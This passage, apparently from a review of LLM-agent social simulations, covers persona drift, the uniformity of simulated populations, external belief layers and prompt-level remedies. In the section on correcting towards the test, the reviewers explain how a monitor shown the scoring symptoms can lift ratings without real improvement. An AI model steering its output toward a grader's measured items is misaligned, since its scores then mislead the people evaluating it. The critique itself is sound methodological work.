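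The researchers regenerated the village's dialogues with this method. For comparison, they generated three versions of each line and had the model choose the best. GPT-4 scored the dialogues from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted scores below 8 as errors.

| Version | Dialogues with factual errors | Dialogues with inconsistencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original log | 24.5% | 37.2% |
| Best of three lines | 25.5% | 39.7% |
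| Screening, diagnosis and regeneration | 19.0% | 32.4% |

The number of dialogues that mentioned "collaboration" fell by up to 44%. Two people who rated the last tenth of the dialogues also scored the corrected ones higher, with averages of 8.57 versus 6.90 for factual accuracy and 6.14 versus 5.00 for consistency. The two raters agreed only moderately.

Almost a third of the corrected dialogues still contained inconsistencies. On 50 lines that the researchers had labelled by hand, screening and diagnosis caught 88% of the problematic ones, but about a third of the flagged lines were fine. Rewriting those lines wastes time and money, though the new versions still have to pass the checks.

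The experiment also did not test how well the method would stop a falsehood from spreading. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers reused the memories from the original log, so a corrected line did not change what agents remembered later. Even if the program had prevented John's claim about Jennifer, a later prompt could still have contained a memory of it. The benefit might be larger in a full rerun, because each correction could prevent later errors.

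One of their additional tests weakly suggests that memories carried errors. In the last tenth of the dialogues, removing memories from the prompt lowered the rate of factual errors from 27.6% to 17.9%. But that tenth has only about 29 dialogues, so the difference is about three dialogues.

### Agents that rewrite their own personas

In most simulations the persona is fixed, so researchers can compare the agent with it. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their personas. They placed 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a desert where water was scarce. Each agent had a fixed original profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a copy that it could edit. It gave each new memory an importance score, and when the total reached a threshold, it reread both profiles and some of its memories and decided whether to edit the copy.

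The program recorded the profiles at fixed intervals as well as after revisions. If it had recorded only the revisions, the log would have overrepresented agents that changed.

Across nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. Sela, a helpful character, added "I will not lie to myself about why I am afraid". Drusa, a ruthless one, resolved not to use spiritual language to disguise a will to power. In a separate set of shorter runs, five of 25 agents revised their profiles when the threshold was 40, two when it was 80 and one when it was 150. A few ruthless characters added rules that protected others.

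A ruthless character that becomes kinder might be returning to the model's default, but Ng and colleagues say they can't establish this. Scarcity could have prompted the change, or the instruction to compare two profiles could have suggested that the character should have developed. They propose running the same world with agents that have no persona. If those agents wrote similar rules, the model's training would be a likely source.

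Death also affected which agents had a chance to change. One self-interested character, Hale, revised its profile five times in one run, but died before its first reflection in six of the other eight. A revised profile only describes an agent, and Ng and colleagues did not establish that agents who promised to stop deceiving themselves then behaved differently.

### What a log can establish without a control run

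A log is good evidence of what agents said and when. It can show that John contradicted Jennifer, or that an Indian agent accepted a Nigerian one as Russian. It can also show how an unusual claim probably spread. If five villagers repeat the same invented story about Jennifer after talking to John, they probably got it from him or from one another. Repetition of a common word such as "collaboration" is weaker evidence of spread, because one model writes every character's lines and might have produced the word each time independently.

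A researcher could test this by running the simulated village many times and, in half of the runs, replacing one of John's lines with the false claim that Jennifer is running for mayor. The other runs would show how often the model generates the claim without the planted line.

Removing the conversation altogether also removes the agents' own writing, a limitation that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues acknowledge in their control. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) addresses this by adding a condition in which agents write private notes instead of talking. In the main condition, groups of eight identical agents, given one of two short private briefs, talked in pairs for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget. They took a personality test unrelated to the topic before and after the conversations. A second set of agents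 had the same briefs but no conversations. The agents that wrote notes made as many calls to the model as those that talked.

Zheng and colleagues added up how far each agent's five trait scores moved. In two scenarios, agents who talked changed by 0.92 and 0.91 points more than agents who neither talked nor wrote. Agents who wrote alone changed by 0.69 and 0.71 points more. The differences between talking and writing alone, 0.23 and 0.20, were not statistically significant. About three quarters of the effect also appeared in agents who wrote alone, although the paper's title attributes it to social interaction.

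A large simulated population may provide little evidence, because agents who share a simulation affect one another. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues count each group of eight agents as one observation. By that standard, the original log of the Generative Agents village is a single observation, despite its 25 characters and 290 dialogues. If one chance remark early in the morning started the talk of collaboration, the characters might have favoured a different word in another run.

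## Comparisons of simulated populations with real variety

Every agent in a simulated population can pass its individual checks while the population is still far more uniform than the people it represents. Suppose 100 residents of Ruth's town rate the closure of Mill Street from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and each rating is equally common. A researcher writes a persona for each resident that says whether they are against the closure, undecided or in favour, and has a model answer the same question.

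| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Agents | 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

Every agent takes the side its persona specifies, so a judge would pass all 100, and the average rating is 3 in both groups. But the variance is 2.0 among the residents and 0.8 among the agents. The personas do not specify how strongly anyone feels, and the model chose the mild answer every time. A researcher using the agents to predict whether the closure would cause protests would miss the 20 residents most strongly against it.

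The loss also appears as a drop in the effective number of answers, 1/Σp², where p is the share of the population that gives each answer. This number is 1/(5 × 0.2²) = 5 for the residents and 1/(0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 2.8 for the agents.

### Coverage, uniformity and complexity

A simulated population can also be too uniform in ways that appear only when answers to many questions are considered together. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, hobbies and political views. Each model filled in a personality questionnaire for every persona, rating 44 statements from 1 to 5. The researchers treated each agent's answers as a point in a 44-dimensional space and compared the resulting cloud of points with one made from the answers of 2,058 Americans.

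Coverage measures how much of the variety among real people the agents capture. A sphere around each person extends to that person's k-th nearest human neighbour, and coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one agent. If all the agents resemble the average person, the spheres around unusual people stay empty.

Uniformity measures whether the agents form clumps. The program picks some agents and an equal number of random places in the region they occupy, then measures the distance from each to the nearest other agent. If A is the total distance for the random places and B the total for the agents, the Hopkins statistic is

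H = A / (A + B)

H is about 0.5 for points scattered at random. In a clumped population, most random places fall in the gaps, while each agent has a close neighbour. For example, if random places are on average 3 units from the nearest agent and agents are on average 1 unit from their nearest neighbour, H is 0.75.

Complexity estimates in how many independent ways the agents differ. It uses the distances r₁ to rₖ from an agent to its k nearest neighbours:

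Dimension = −1 / [1/(k − 1) × Σ ln(rₗ/rₖ)], summed over l = 1 to k − 1

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, as along a line, give an estimated dimension of 1.3. On a flat surface, the number of neighbours grows faster with distance, and distances of 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2 give an estimate of 2.5. With more neighbours, the estimates get closer to the true values of 1 and 2.

| Population | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Dimension | Answers effectively used |
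|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.35 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

With seven of the eight models, the agents clustered more than people did and used fewer of the available answers. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the middle answer 83.7% of the time. Qwen3-4B's agents gave answers close to those of most of the Americans, but differed from one another in only about half as many ways as the Americans did. MiniMax-M2-Her scored best on variety, but its agents' answers were close to those of just 6% of the Americans. Their personas also had little effect on what they wrote, since three self-introductions by the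 same persona differed almost as much as introductions by different personas.

Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage and dimension only slightly and made the clumping worse.

Some of the gap may come from the personas. Each persona lists five personality traits as low, neutral or high, so even agents that followed their personas perfectly would form clumps that people do not. Xiao and colleagues consider their comparison lenient because the personas come from several countries, and a worldwide sample of people would be harder to cover than an American one. Their argument may hold for coverage, but it does not address the clumping.

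### Faithful agents and exaggerated ones

The models that followed their personas best also exaggerated them. Xiao and colleagues compared agents whose personas rated them high on a trait with agents rated low. They measured the difference using Cohen's d, which divides the gap between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. For the five models that followed the assigned traits most closely, d was between 7.7 and 13.7, whereas psychologists call a value of 2 "huge".

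That benchmark is too strict because it comes from comparisons between groups such as men and women, whereas the two groups of agents differ by definition in the trait the questionnaire measures. If people's scores on a trait follow a bell curve, comparing the top third with the bottom third gives a d of about 4. The effect sizes for the five models were still far larger than this.

The results also changed with the task. When the agents judged 131 moral dilemmas, Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas on 17 of them, while CoSER-Llama-8B, the most uniform model on the personality test, used the widest range of answers. Political views explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's judgments. This may not be a failure, because the prompt told the agents to judge as impartial observers and the study has no human answers for comparison.

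Three of the models in the table were made by training others in the table to play characters. CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B with further training on literary characters, and it covered a third as much of the personality space as the original. Xiao and colleagues trained CoSER-Qwen-32B from Qwen3-32B in a similar way, and its coverage also fell, but by less. HER-32B also started from Qwen3-32B, with reinforcement learning added to this kind of training, and had lower coverage than either.

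The researchers conclude that training a model on personas makes its simulated populations less varied. The coverage figures support this, but HER-32B came closer to people than the original Qwen3-32B did on the other three measures in the table. On the moral dilemmas, both CoSER-Llama-8B and HER-32B gave a wider range of answers than the models they came from. The loss of variety is therefore clearest for personality, and for training that stops before reinforcement learning.

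### Forty agents and one popular option

Agents' decisions can also cluster on one option. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, wrote character descriptions based on the World Values Survey answers of 2,414 people in Turkey. In each run, 40 of these characters separately chose one of several reactions to a scenario. For comparison, Özkan asked the same model, in a single request, how the whole population would divide among the options, and averaged three replies. Asking for probabilities instead of one answer is called verbalized sampling.

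To measure how spread out the choices were, Özkan used entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of agents choosing each option. Suppose 27 of the 40 agents choose the first option, 11 the second and 2 the third. The shares are 0.675, 0.275 and 0.05, so

Entropy = 0.675 × 0.393 + 0.275 × 1.291 + 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.265 + 0.355 + 0.150 = 0.77

The average run in the study had an entropy of 0.77 nats, which means its choices were as spread out as a hypothetical even split among e^0.77 ≈ 2.2 options.

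| | One request for the distribution | 40 separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most popular option | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Entropy in nats | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| Even split with the same entropy | 4.3 options | 2.2 options |

Özkan counted a run as collapsed if the share of agents choosing the most popular option was more than 0.15 above the largest share in the requested distribution. By this standard, 17 of the 20 runs collapsed. In a larger set of 16 scenarios, the agents' choices were most concentrated where one option was the sensible one. But the agents also agreed on matters of taste, and 96% made the same choice on one question about food.

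Both columns of the table come from a model, so the difference between them does not measure how agents differ from people. The requested distribution is probably too wide. When Özkan compared both methods with real survey answers, ordinary persona prompting gave 40–56% of the human standard deviation, while asking the model for the distribution gave 126–137%. If the same holds for the scenarios, part of the difference in entropy arises because the requested distribution exaggerates human variety.

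Özkan tested both methods on a past national election in which the largest party won 42.6% of the vote. Separate agents gave that party 88.0%. The requested distribution came close to the official result, though the model could have remembered that result from its training data. Özkan also checked whether the requested distribution responds to relevant information. A relevant change to the prompt moved the average opinion by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but an irrelevant one moved it by 1.49. Asking for the distribution may therefore reproduce what a model remembers about a population but be unable to predict how that population would react to something new.

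To fix this, Özkan proposes requesting the distribution once and then assigning each character an answer that fits both its profile and the overall shares. This needs one request per scenario, however many characters there are. It also means the characters no longer decide anything themselves.

### Longer personas, smaller differences

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that adding detail to personas, an obvious way to make agents more distinct, can make them less distinct inside a model. They started with personas that gave only age and gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a background. Each persona answered the same questions about taste and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity into one vector per persona and measured the average distance between vectors.

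| Persona includes | Qwen-72B without chat training | Qwen-72B with chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 9.13 | 14.38 |
| Education as well | 7.13 | 7.55 |
| Decision style as well | 6.89 | 6.33 |
| Background as well | 5.97 | 5.90 |

The distance fell by 59% in the chat model, mostly with the first addition. To test whether longer prompts caused the fall, Bhattacharyya and colleagues kept the attributes the same and varied the length of the description. A bare table of 12 tokens gave a distance of 9.9. Descriptions of 15 to 2,050 tokens gave distances of 13.1 to 15.4, and the longest gave the largest. Rewording the personas changed the distance by only about 3%. Length and wording therefore do not explain the fall. The researchers suggest that the attributes interfere with one another inside the model.

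They also conclude that chat training makes the contraction worse, because the chat models had a larger percentage fall. The table suggests a different reading. The chat version of Qwen fell further because it started higher, and both versions ended at almost the same distance. The same was roughly true of a large Llama model.

The researchers also tested behaviour, which distances between vectors do not measure. They asked whether groups of people who disagree strongly, such as those of different ages and incomes, also disagree when a model plays them. Across three tasks, the correlation between human and simulated disagreement ranged from −0.37 to 0.30. These correlations are poor, but the researchers had picked pairs of groups with especially strong disagreement, and correlations tend to be weaker when the cases vary little. The test also did not compare short personas with long ones,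 so the evidence that added detail makes agents more alike comes mainly from the model's internal vectors.

### What an average person can and cannot show

Wu and colleagues, who coined the term "average persona", attribute the effect to training, which rewards a model for predicting likely text and so favours common opinions over rare ones. In one experiment they cite, players had to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human guesses (33, 50 and 66) but rarely the others.

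They distinguish two cases. If the agents' average matches that of people and only the variety is missing, a researcher can still make claims about broad collective patterns, but should be cautious about exact proportions and should not interpret the path of an individual agent. If the average is wrong too, the simulation may not be able to support any claim about real people. To find out which case applies, researchers need to compare both the average and the spread with human data. Of the nine studies in their review whose questions depended heavily on differences between people, only four made both comparisons.

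Matching the human average is weak evidence that a simulated population varies as people do. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models repeat an unpublished Korean experiment on buying instant noodles. Models that matched the human averages well could still get the spread of quantities wrong. None did better than a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions and used the pooled human distribution for every condition.

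To decide how much variety a study needs, Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether its question could still be answered if every agent were the average person. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation passes this test, because neighbourhoods separate even when everyone has the same mild preference. Mark Granovetter's threshold model fails it, because the outcome depends on how people differ. Suppose each of 100 residents will sign a petition once a certain number of others have signed, and each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99. The first resident signs unprompted, the second follows, and so on until everybody has signed. If all 100 instead have the average threshold of 49.5, nobody signs. A simulation of average residents would therefore get even the broad pattern wrong.

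### Differences that last

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated Americans with respondents to three surveys and found that the simulated people were too predictable. Their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real respondents, and party allegiance explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model in the study, was the most extreme on every measure. But it answered all the questions in one reply, while the other models answered them separately, and this may have made its answers more consistent with one another. Researchers can try to add the missing variety, but some methods add only noise.

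Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, lowered these correlations, as did longer backstories and instructions to avoid party stereotypes. The simulated population looked more varied mostly because its agents answered the same questions inconsistently. If two opinions correlate at 0.6 when everyone answers consistently, and each answer has a reliability of only 0.5, the observed correlation is about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. With these changes, Qwen's agents were 33–59% as reliable as people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart.

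Bang and colleagues instead gave the agents lasting differences, drawn at random. A quarter of the agents follow politics closely, 35% follow it somewhat and 40% hardly at all. Each also has its own ranking of values such as tradition and security. The less an agent follows politics, the more often its persona includes a view that departs from its party's line.

The program then sharpens each agent's probabilities by raising them to the power of 1/0.15 and rescaling them, which turns a 60–40 preference between two answers into 94–6. Next, it shifts the answers until the totals within each party match published survey results. Together, these steps raised Qwen's reliability on one survey to 95% of the human level and brought the correlation between unrelated issues to 1.10 times that of people. Among methods compared at equal reliability, this one had the smallest correlation error with both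 open models on all three surveys, though the error was still larger than between two samples of people. The agents only answered questions, so the study does not show whether these differences would last through a conversation.

Some simulated populations are designed to cover a wide range of people rather than to match a real population. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) have a model repeatedly rewrite the program that creates personas, keeping versions that cover a wider range of traits. Such a population is useful for testing how a product might fail for unusual people, but the number of agents who hold an opinion can't be used to estimate how common that opinion is among real people. The review *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) also warns that forcing agents into distinctive roles can turn them into caricatures.

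### Several models in one population

If agents are alike because one model writes all their lines, using several models should make them more varied. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) measures the effects of personas and of multiple models separately, by comparing creative work made with one Qwen model without personas, the same model with personas, and five models with personas. Both the personas and the extra models increased diversity.

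However, differences between models need not resemble differences between people. In Roytburg and Ippolito's social network, a classifier used vocabulary and style to identify which model wrote a text 92% of the time, but identified the persona only 33% of the time. The same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss-20b played it and 8.9 when Magistral Small did. If gpt-oss-20b played all the shopkeepers, a researcher might wrongly conclude that shopkeepers are influential.

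Rotating the models among the personas, as Roytburg and Ippolito did, prevents this mistake but does not make the personas vary as real people do. Wu and colleagues point to experiments in which even mixed groups of models settled on a few strategies.

### Keeping beliefs outside the text

A third control has the model write each agent's messages while a separate program updates the agent's beliefs. This is meant to prevent drift like that in debates between partisans, where agents moved towards the model's own opinion. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, store each agent's belief as a probability outside the text. Before an agent speaks, the program turns this probability into a phrase such as "genuinely torn" and puts it in the prompt. After the agent speaks, a model rates in a separate request how strongly the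 message supports one side, from 0 to 1. The program uses that rating, e, to update every listener's belief.

Each belief consists of two running totals, α for evidence in favour and β for evidence against, and the belief itself is b = α/(α + β). When the agent hears a message,

New α = α₀ + γ(α − α₀) + e

New β = β₀ + γ(β − β₀) + (1 − e)

Here α₀ and β₀ are the starting totals, and their sum, κ, sets how stubborn the agent is. The factor γ, which the researchers fixed at 0.7, gradually reduces the weight of what the agent has heard, but not the weight of its starting opinion.

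Suppose Ruth starts with a belief of 0.2 in the closure and κ = 4, so α₀ = 0.8 and β₀ = 3.2. Omar makes a speech that rates 0.9. Since Ruth has heard nothing before, the middle terms are zero:

New α = 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7

New β = 3.2 + 0.1 = 3.3

New belief = 1.7/5 = 0.34

If κ were 16, the same speech would move her only to 4.1/17 ≈ 0.24. If she kept hearing speeches rated 0.9, her belief would level off at about 0.52 with κ = 4 and 0.32 with κ = 16. Without forgetting (γ = 1), her belief would approach 0.9 however stubborn she was, because the evidence would accumulate until it outweighed her starting opinion.

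Akbar and colleagues tested the method with four models. Twenty agents discussed transport in an invented town for 20 rounds, and each run used one model. When some agents were stubborn and others were not, disagreement lasted, and the final beliefs closely matched the Friedkin–Johnsen model's predictions (R² of 0.93 to 0.99). The researchers also used the changes in listeners' beliefs to rank the agents by stubbornness. The ranking was correct every time, although the agents seemed somewhat less stubborn than their settings specified.

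Agents with hardly any stubbornness should all have agreed at about 0.50, the average of their starting beliefs. GPT-5.4's agents did, and GPT-5.4-mini's settled at 0.44. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's agents ended at 0.15 and Llama 4 Scout's at 0.01. In these two models, speaking and rating together tended to shift messages towards one side. For example, a mild belief of 0.35 reached Claude's listeners as 0.24. Because the agents had no firm opinions, these small errors accumulated round after round. The program had logged every belief and rating, so the researchers could trace the false consensus to its source.

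The rating measures which side a message supports, not how good its reasoning is. When Lena tells Ruth that the street would close only after the deliveries, she answers Ruth's one objection, but the formula treats her message like any other of the same strength. Omar could move Ruth just as far by repeating a slogan. The belief layer can control how much Ruth changes her mind, but not whether she does so for a good reason.

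### When imposed variety counts as a result

After Bang and colleagues adjust their agents' answers, each party's totals match the survey because the program made them match, so this agreement is not a finding. The correlations between opinions on different issues are a fairer test, because the program did not adjust them directly. The researchers also tuned their settings on half of one survey and then used them on two others, so the improvement on those two was not built in.

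In experiments with people, a committed minority can suddenly win over the majority once it reaches a certain size. In the belief layer, Akbar and colleagues increased the share of committed agents from 5% to 40% and saw only a smooth rise in support. They also proved that their formula can't produce a tipping point, so this result is not evidence about real minorities. By contrast, nobody had imposed the false consensus among Llama's agents, so it is a real finding, but about Llama's use of language rather than about towns.

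One check is to run the formula on the numbers without the conversation. If the outcome is the same, the dialogue added nothing to it. The close match with the Friedkin–Johnsen predictions means that the control worked, but by this standard it also means that a few lines of arithmetic could have replaced most of the discussion.

Researchers can learn more from a simulation if they impose variety only at the start. They could draw the first opinions on Mill Street from a real survey, let the simulated residents talk without a formula, and rerun the meeting with and without Lena's news about the deliveries. Unlike the initial split, which would be an input, the difference between the two sets of meetings would be a result, though it could still reflect how the model responds to such news rather than how real residents would.

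## Trials of remedies that leave the model unchanged

A belief layer calculates an agent's opinion outside the model. Most remedies for drift are less drastic and change only the text the model reads. The simulation program can repeat the persona, relabel the transcript or leave parts of it out. Most of these methods need no retraining or access to the model's internals, so researchers can use them with models they can reach only by sending text.

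### Five treatments for a fading student

Leins and colleagues tested five treatments, and the agents whose ADHD symptoms faded so steeply were the control group. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) played a student telling a friend about the school day. The student had either strong or moderate symptoms, and the two personas differed only in words such as "often" and "sometimes". DeepSeek played the friend and was told to ask short questions and keep to lectures, group work and homework. The researchers ran 25 conversations for each combination of model, persona and condition, 1,200 in all. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student.

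After every block of four messages, the same four models rated the student on 18 symptoms, for a total of up to 54 points, without seeing the persona. In the treated groups, the program could then add one of three kinds of message to the student's context:

- the whole persona again, word for word
- a two-sentence reminder to reflect the persona in the system prompt
- a behaviour-specific instruction, written for the occasion by another model, the monitor.

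The monitor read the persona, the last four messages, and a table comparing each symptom's latest rating with its rating in the first block. It then wrote two to four sentences on what the student should show more or less of. If restlessness had faded, for instance, the monitor might tell the student to mention how hard it was to sit through the lecture.

Each message affected only the student's next reply. The friend never saw it, and the program did not keep it in the transcript. Some students got messages on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth blocks. Others got one whenever their total rating had moved at least about 4.3 points from its level in the first block. The researchers tested the behaviour-specific instruction only with this second kind of timing.

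| Treatment | First block | Last block | Points lost per block after the second | Reduction in that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Whole persona, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
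| Behaviour-specific, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

All the treatments slowed the decline without stopping it. The untreated students' ratings were still falling at the end, whereas Dongre and colleagues found that the divergence they measured leveled off.

The percentages cover only the period after the second block, because no treatment could take effect earlier. Over the whole conversation, students with behaviour-specific instructions lost 7.7 points, 61% less than the 19.9 points untreated students lost. At the fitted rate, they lost only about 1.6 of those 7.7 points after the second block. Most of the loss came before the first instruction, so a researcher who uses this method should give the first instruction earlier.

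### Reminders that wear off

Intervening only when drift was detected had no overall advantage over intervening on a fixed schedule (p = 0.77). It also took more messages. The typical student on drift detection got five short reminders or four repetitions of the persona, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues point out that drift detection can act only after the student has changed.

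The effect of a repetition also seems brief. Among students who got the whole persona on the fixed schedule, the average rating rose by 0.8 points when a repetition came between two ratings and fell by 5.2 points when none did. The second figure is inflated because it includes the steep fall at the start. But these students scored significantly higher than untreated ones only in blocks 3, 5 and 7, each of which came straight after a repetition. Block 7 was the last, so the final rating of 13.2 makes the treatment's effect look more lasting than it was.

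In a rough follow-up, the researchers repeated the persona five times instead of three. The rating in block 6, which had no fresh repetition in the earlier schedule, rose by 4.6 points, but the final rating hardly changed (13.6 instead of 13.2). If each repetition helps for only a reply or two, the obvious schedule is to repeat the persona before every reply, but the trial did not include this.

Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, by 0.28 points per block. The difference was significant overall but not for the strong or the moderate persona alone. For students with moderate symptoms, short reminders had no significant benefit over no treatment. Leins and colleagues suggest that a general reminder may be enough to restore a striking persona but gives too little guidance for a subtle one.

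The trial also had no placebo. Any interruption might change the model's settled style, even one that doesn't mention the persona. Ding and colleagues checked for this in their coding sessions. They inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model that it was an AI assistant and demonstrated a format. Compliance with four other strict formats rose by 8.1 percentage points, but an exchange with the same structure and no persona content did just as well. In the ADHD trial, a message of the same length about the school's lunch menu would have shown how much of the 35% came from mentioning the persona.

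### Correcting towards the test

A more serious problem with the 87% figure is that the monitor received ratings for the same 18 symptoms that were summed to measure success. If the rating for fidgeting fell, the monitor could prompt the student to fidget, and the judges would then rate fidgeting higher. The score could recover without the student becoming any more convincing, as Leins and colleagues acknowledge.

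The monitor's target was also the student's own first block rather than the persona, so a student who began with too few symptoms could be kept at too few. No humans rated the conversations. DeepSeek served as the friend, the monitor, one of the students and one of the judges.

The study can't show how much of the 87% is real improvement, because the behaviour-specific treatment, unlike the others, used the ratings, took account of the latest conversation and involved a second model. The 35% figure for repeating the persona on a fixed schedule is more reliable, since neither the text nor its timing depended on the ratings.

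A fairer test would show the monitor nine of the symptoms and score the student on the other nine. If the scores on those nine recovered too, the instructions would have strengthened the persona as a whole. The researchers could also ask people who know students with ADHD which transcripts they find more believable.

This is harder to do for other personas. No clinical questionnaire exists for a blunt baker like Ruth, so a researcher would have to write one, and the instructions would then hold her to whatever it listed.

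### One transcript, two points of view

Luo and Laban prevented echoing by relabeling the transcript while leaving the persona unchanged, a method they call egocentric context projection. One of their published conversations, between an adviser and a client who feels overwhelmed by financial planning, can show how it works.

The program stores each message with the name of its speaker and nothing else. If sₖ is the speaker of message k and cₖ is its text, the record after t messages is

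Record = (s₁, c₁), (s₂, c₂), …, (sₜ, cₜ)

Before agent i writes, the program replaces every name with a label from that agent's point of view:

φᵢ(s) = "self" if s is agent i, and "partner" if not

Agent i then reads its persona and the relabelled record:

View of agent i = (φᵢ(s₁), c₁), (φᵢ(s₂), c₂), …, (φᵢ(sₜ), cₜ)

The words and their order stay the same. When the model has written its message, the program stores it under the speaker's name, not under "self", so that it can build the other agent's view from the same record. The first four messages of the conversation would look like this:

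| What the message does | Speaker in the record | Label the client reads | Label the adviser reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the other wants to talk about | Adviser | Partner | Self |
| Says that savings and investments are confusing | Client | Self | Partner |
| Suggests starting with goals and a monthly amount | Adviser | Partner | Self |
| Asks whether the other has considered a budget | Client | Self | Partner |

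The client wrote the last of these messages from an ordinary history, without the new labels. It had come for help but was now giving advice. The adviser agreed that a budget would be useful, and ten messages later the client told the adviser, "I'm here for you."

Some programs, such as Junprung's for the card traders, already do something similar by swapping the "user" and "assistant" labels for each speaker. But swapping may not be enough. One customer agent in the echoing study referred to the hotel's agent as "the user" and took it for a client to be served. The word "partner" does not suggest a client. In Luo and Laban's trial, the ordinary history seems to have given both agents the same labels, so the trial does not show whether "self" and "partner" work better than correctly swapped labels.

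### What the labels changed

Luo and Laban measured drift with 50 personas, each used in three conversations of up to 20 messages. They repeatedly asked the client what values guided its decisions, how it coped with stress and what motivated it, then scored the answers with their embedding measure, on which 0 means no change. The table shows how much the new labels reduced drift when one model played both parts.

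| Model | Values | Coping with stress | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.008 |

These are modest gains. The largest was three quarters of a standard deviation and the smallest a twentieth.

The effect on echoing was far greater. The rates found by human checkers fell from 9%–82% to zero, although the model judge still flagged 3% to 24% of conversations. By the judge's ratings, echoing fell in eight of the nine pairings and rose from 4% to 7% in the other, where DeepSeek was the client and GPT-4o-mini the adviser.

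The people are probably more reliable than the judge. Two of them agreed on 92% of a sample of 200 conversations, with a kappa of 0.72. The judge's published precision of 97%, meaning that people confirmed nearly all the echoing it flagged, doesn't rule out so many false alarms. The published figures match a sample of 50 ordinary conversations in which 43 contained echoing, so only seven could have produced a false alarm. The judge flagged one of those seven, or 14%, which is in line with the 3% to 24%.

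The zero is somewhat uncertain because the paper describes the human checks inconsistently. According to the main text, people checked every conversation that used the new labels, but according to a note to the results, they checked only those the judge had flagged. If the note is right, they would have missed any echoing that the judge missed, and the judge missed six of the 43 cases in the sample of 50.

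Luo and Laban tested the method only on pairs. They suggest extending it to groups by giving each partner a separate label or by calling them all "other". The second option would be a mistake for the Mill Street meeting, because Omar would read that somebody had mentioned £40,000 but not that it was the treasurer.

### Why a client turns into an adviser

Luo and Laban offer three hypotheses about the causes of drift and echoing, which can all be true together.

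Chat models are trained on transcripts that put other people's words under one label and the model's own under another. According to the role-label hypothesis, if the adviser's messages appear to the client's model under the label for its own words, it may continue in the adviser's voice.

The alignment hypothesis resembles Shekkizhar and colleagues' explanation that training teaches models to give help rather than receive it. Luo and Laban add that a model playing a client may more easily slip back into giving suggestions after reading many of them.

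Under the feedback hypothesis, the first slip makes later ones more likely. The client's remark about a budget enters the transcript and becomes an example of how clients talk in the simulation. The adviser then responds in kind, which adds to the effect.

The success of the new labels fits the role-label hypothesis best, as does Batra and colleagues' finding that the odds of an agent favouring a partner's answer at least doubled when the answer carried the agent's own label. But Luo and Laban expect clear labels also to weaken the feedback and give the client fewer cues to act as an assistant, so the labels' success doesn't show which of the three hypotheses is right. Labels also can't explain all of the echoing, because GPT-4o-mini echoed in 57% to 82% of conversations as the client and Qwen-Plus in only 9% to 33%, with the same kind of history. If drift had the same cause as echoing, one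 would expect the labels to have reduced it more than they did.

Researchers could test each of the other hypotheses with an experiment. To test for feedback, they could plant one line of advice among the client's early messages in half of the conversations, keep the labels correct, and count later slips. To test the effect of training, they could compare a chat model with the same model before its chat training.

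### Forgetting the oldest messages

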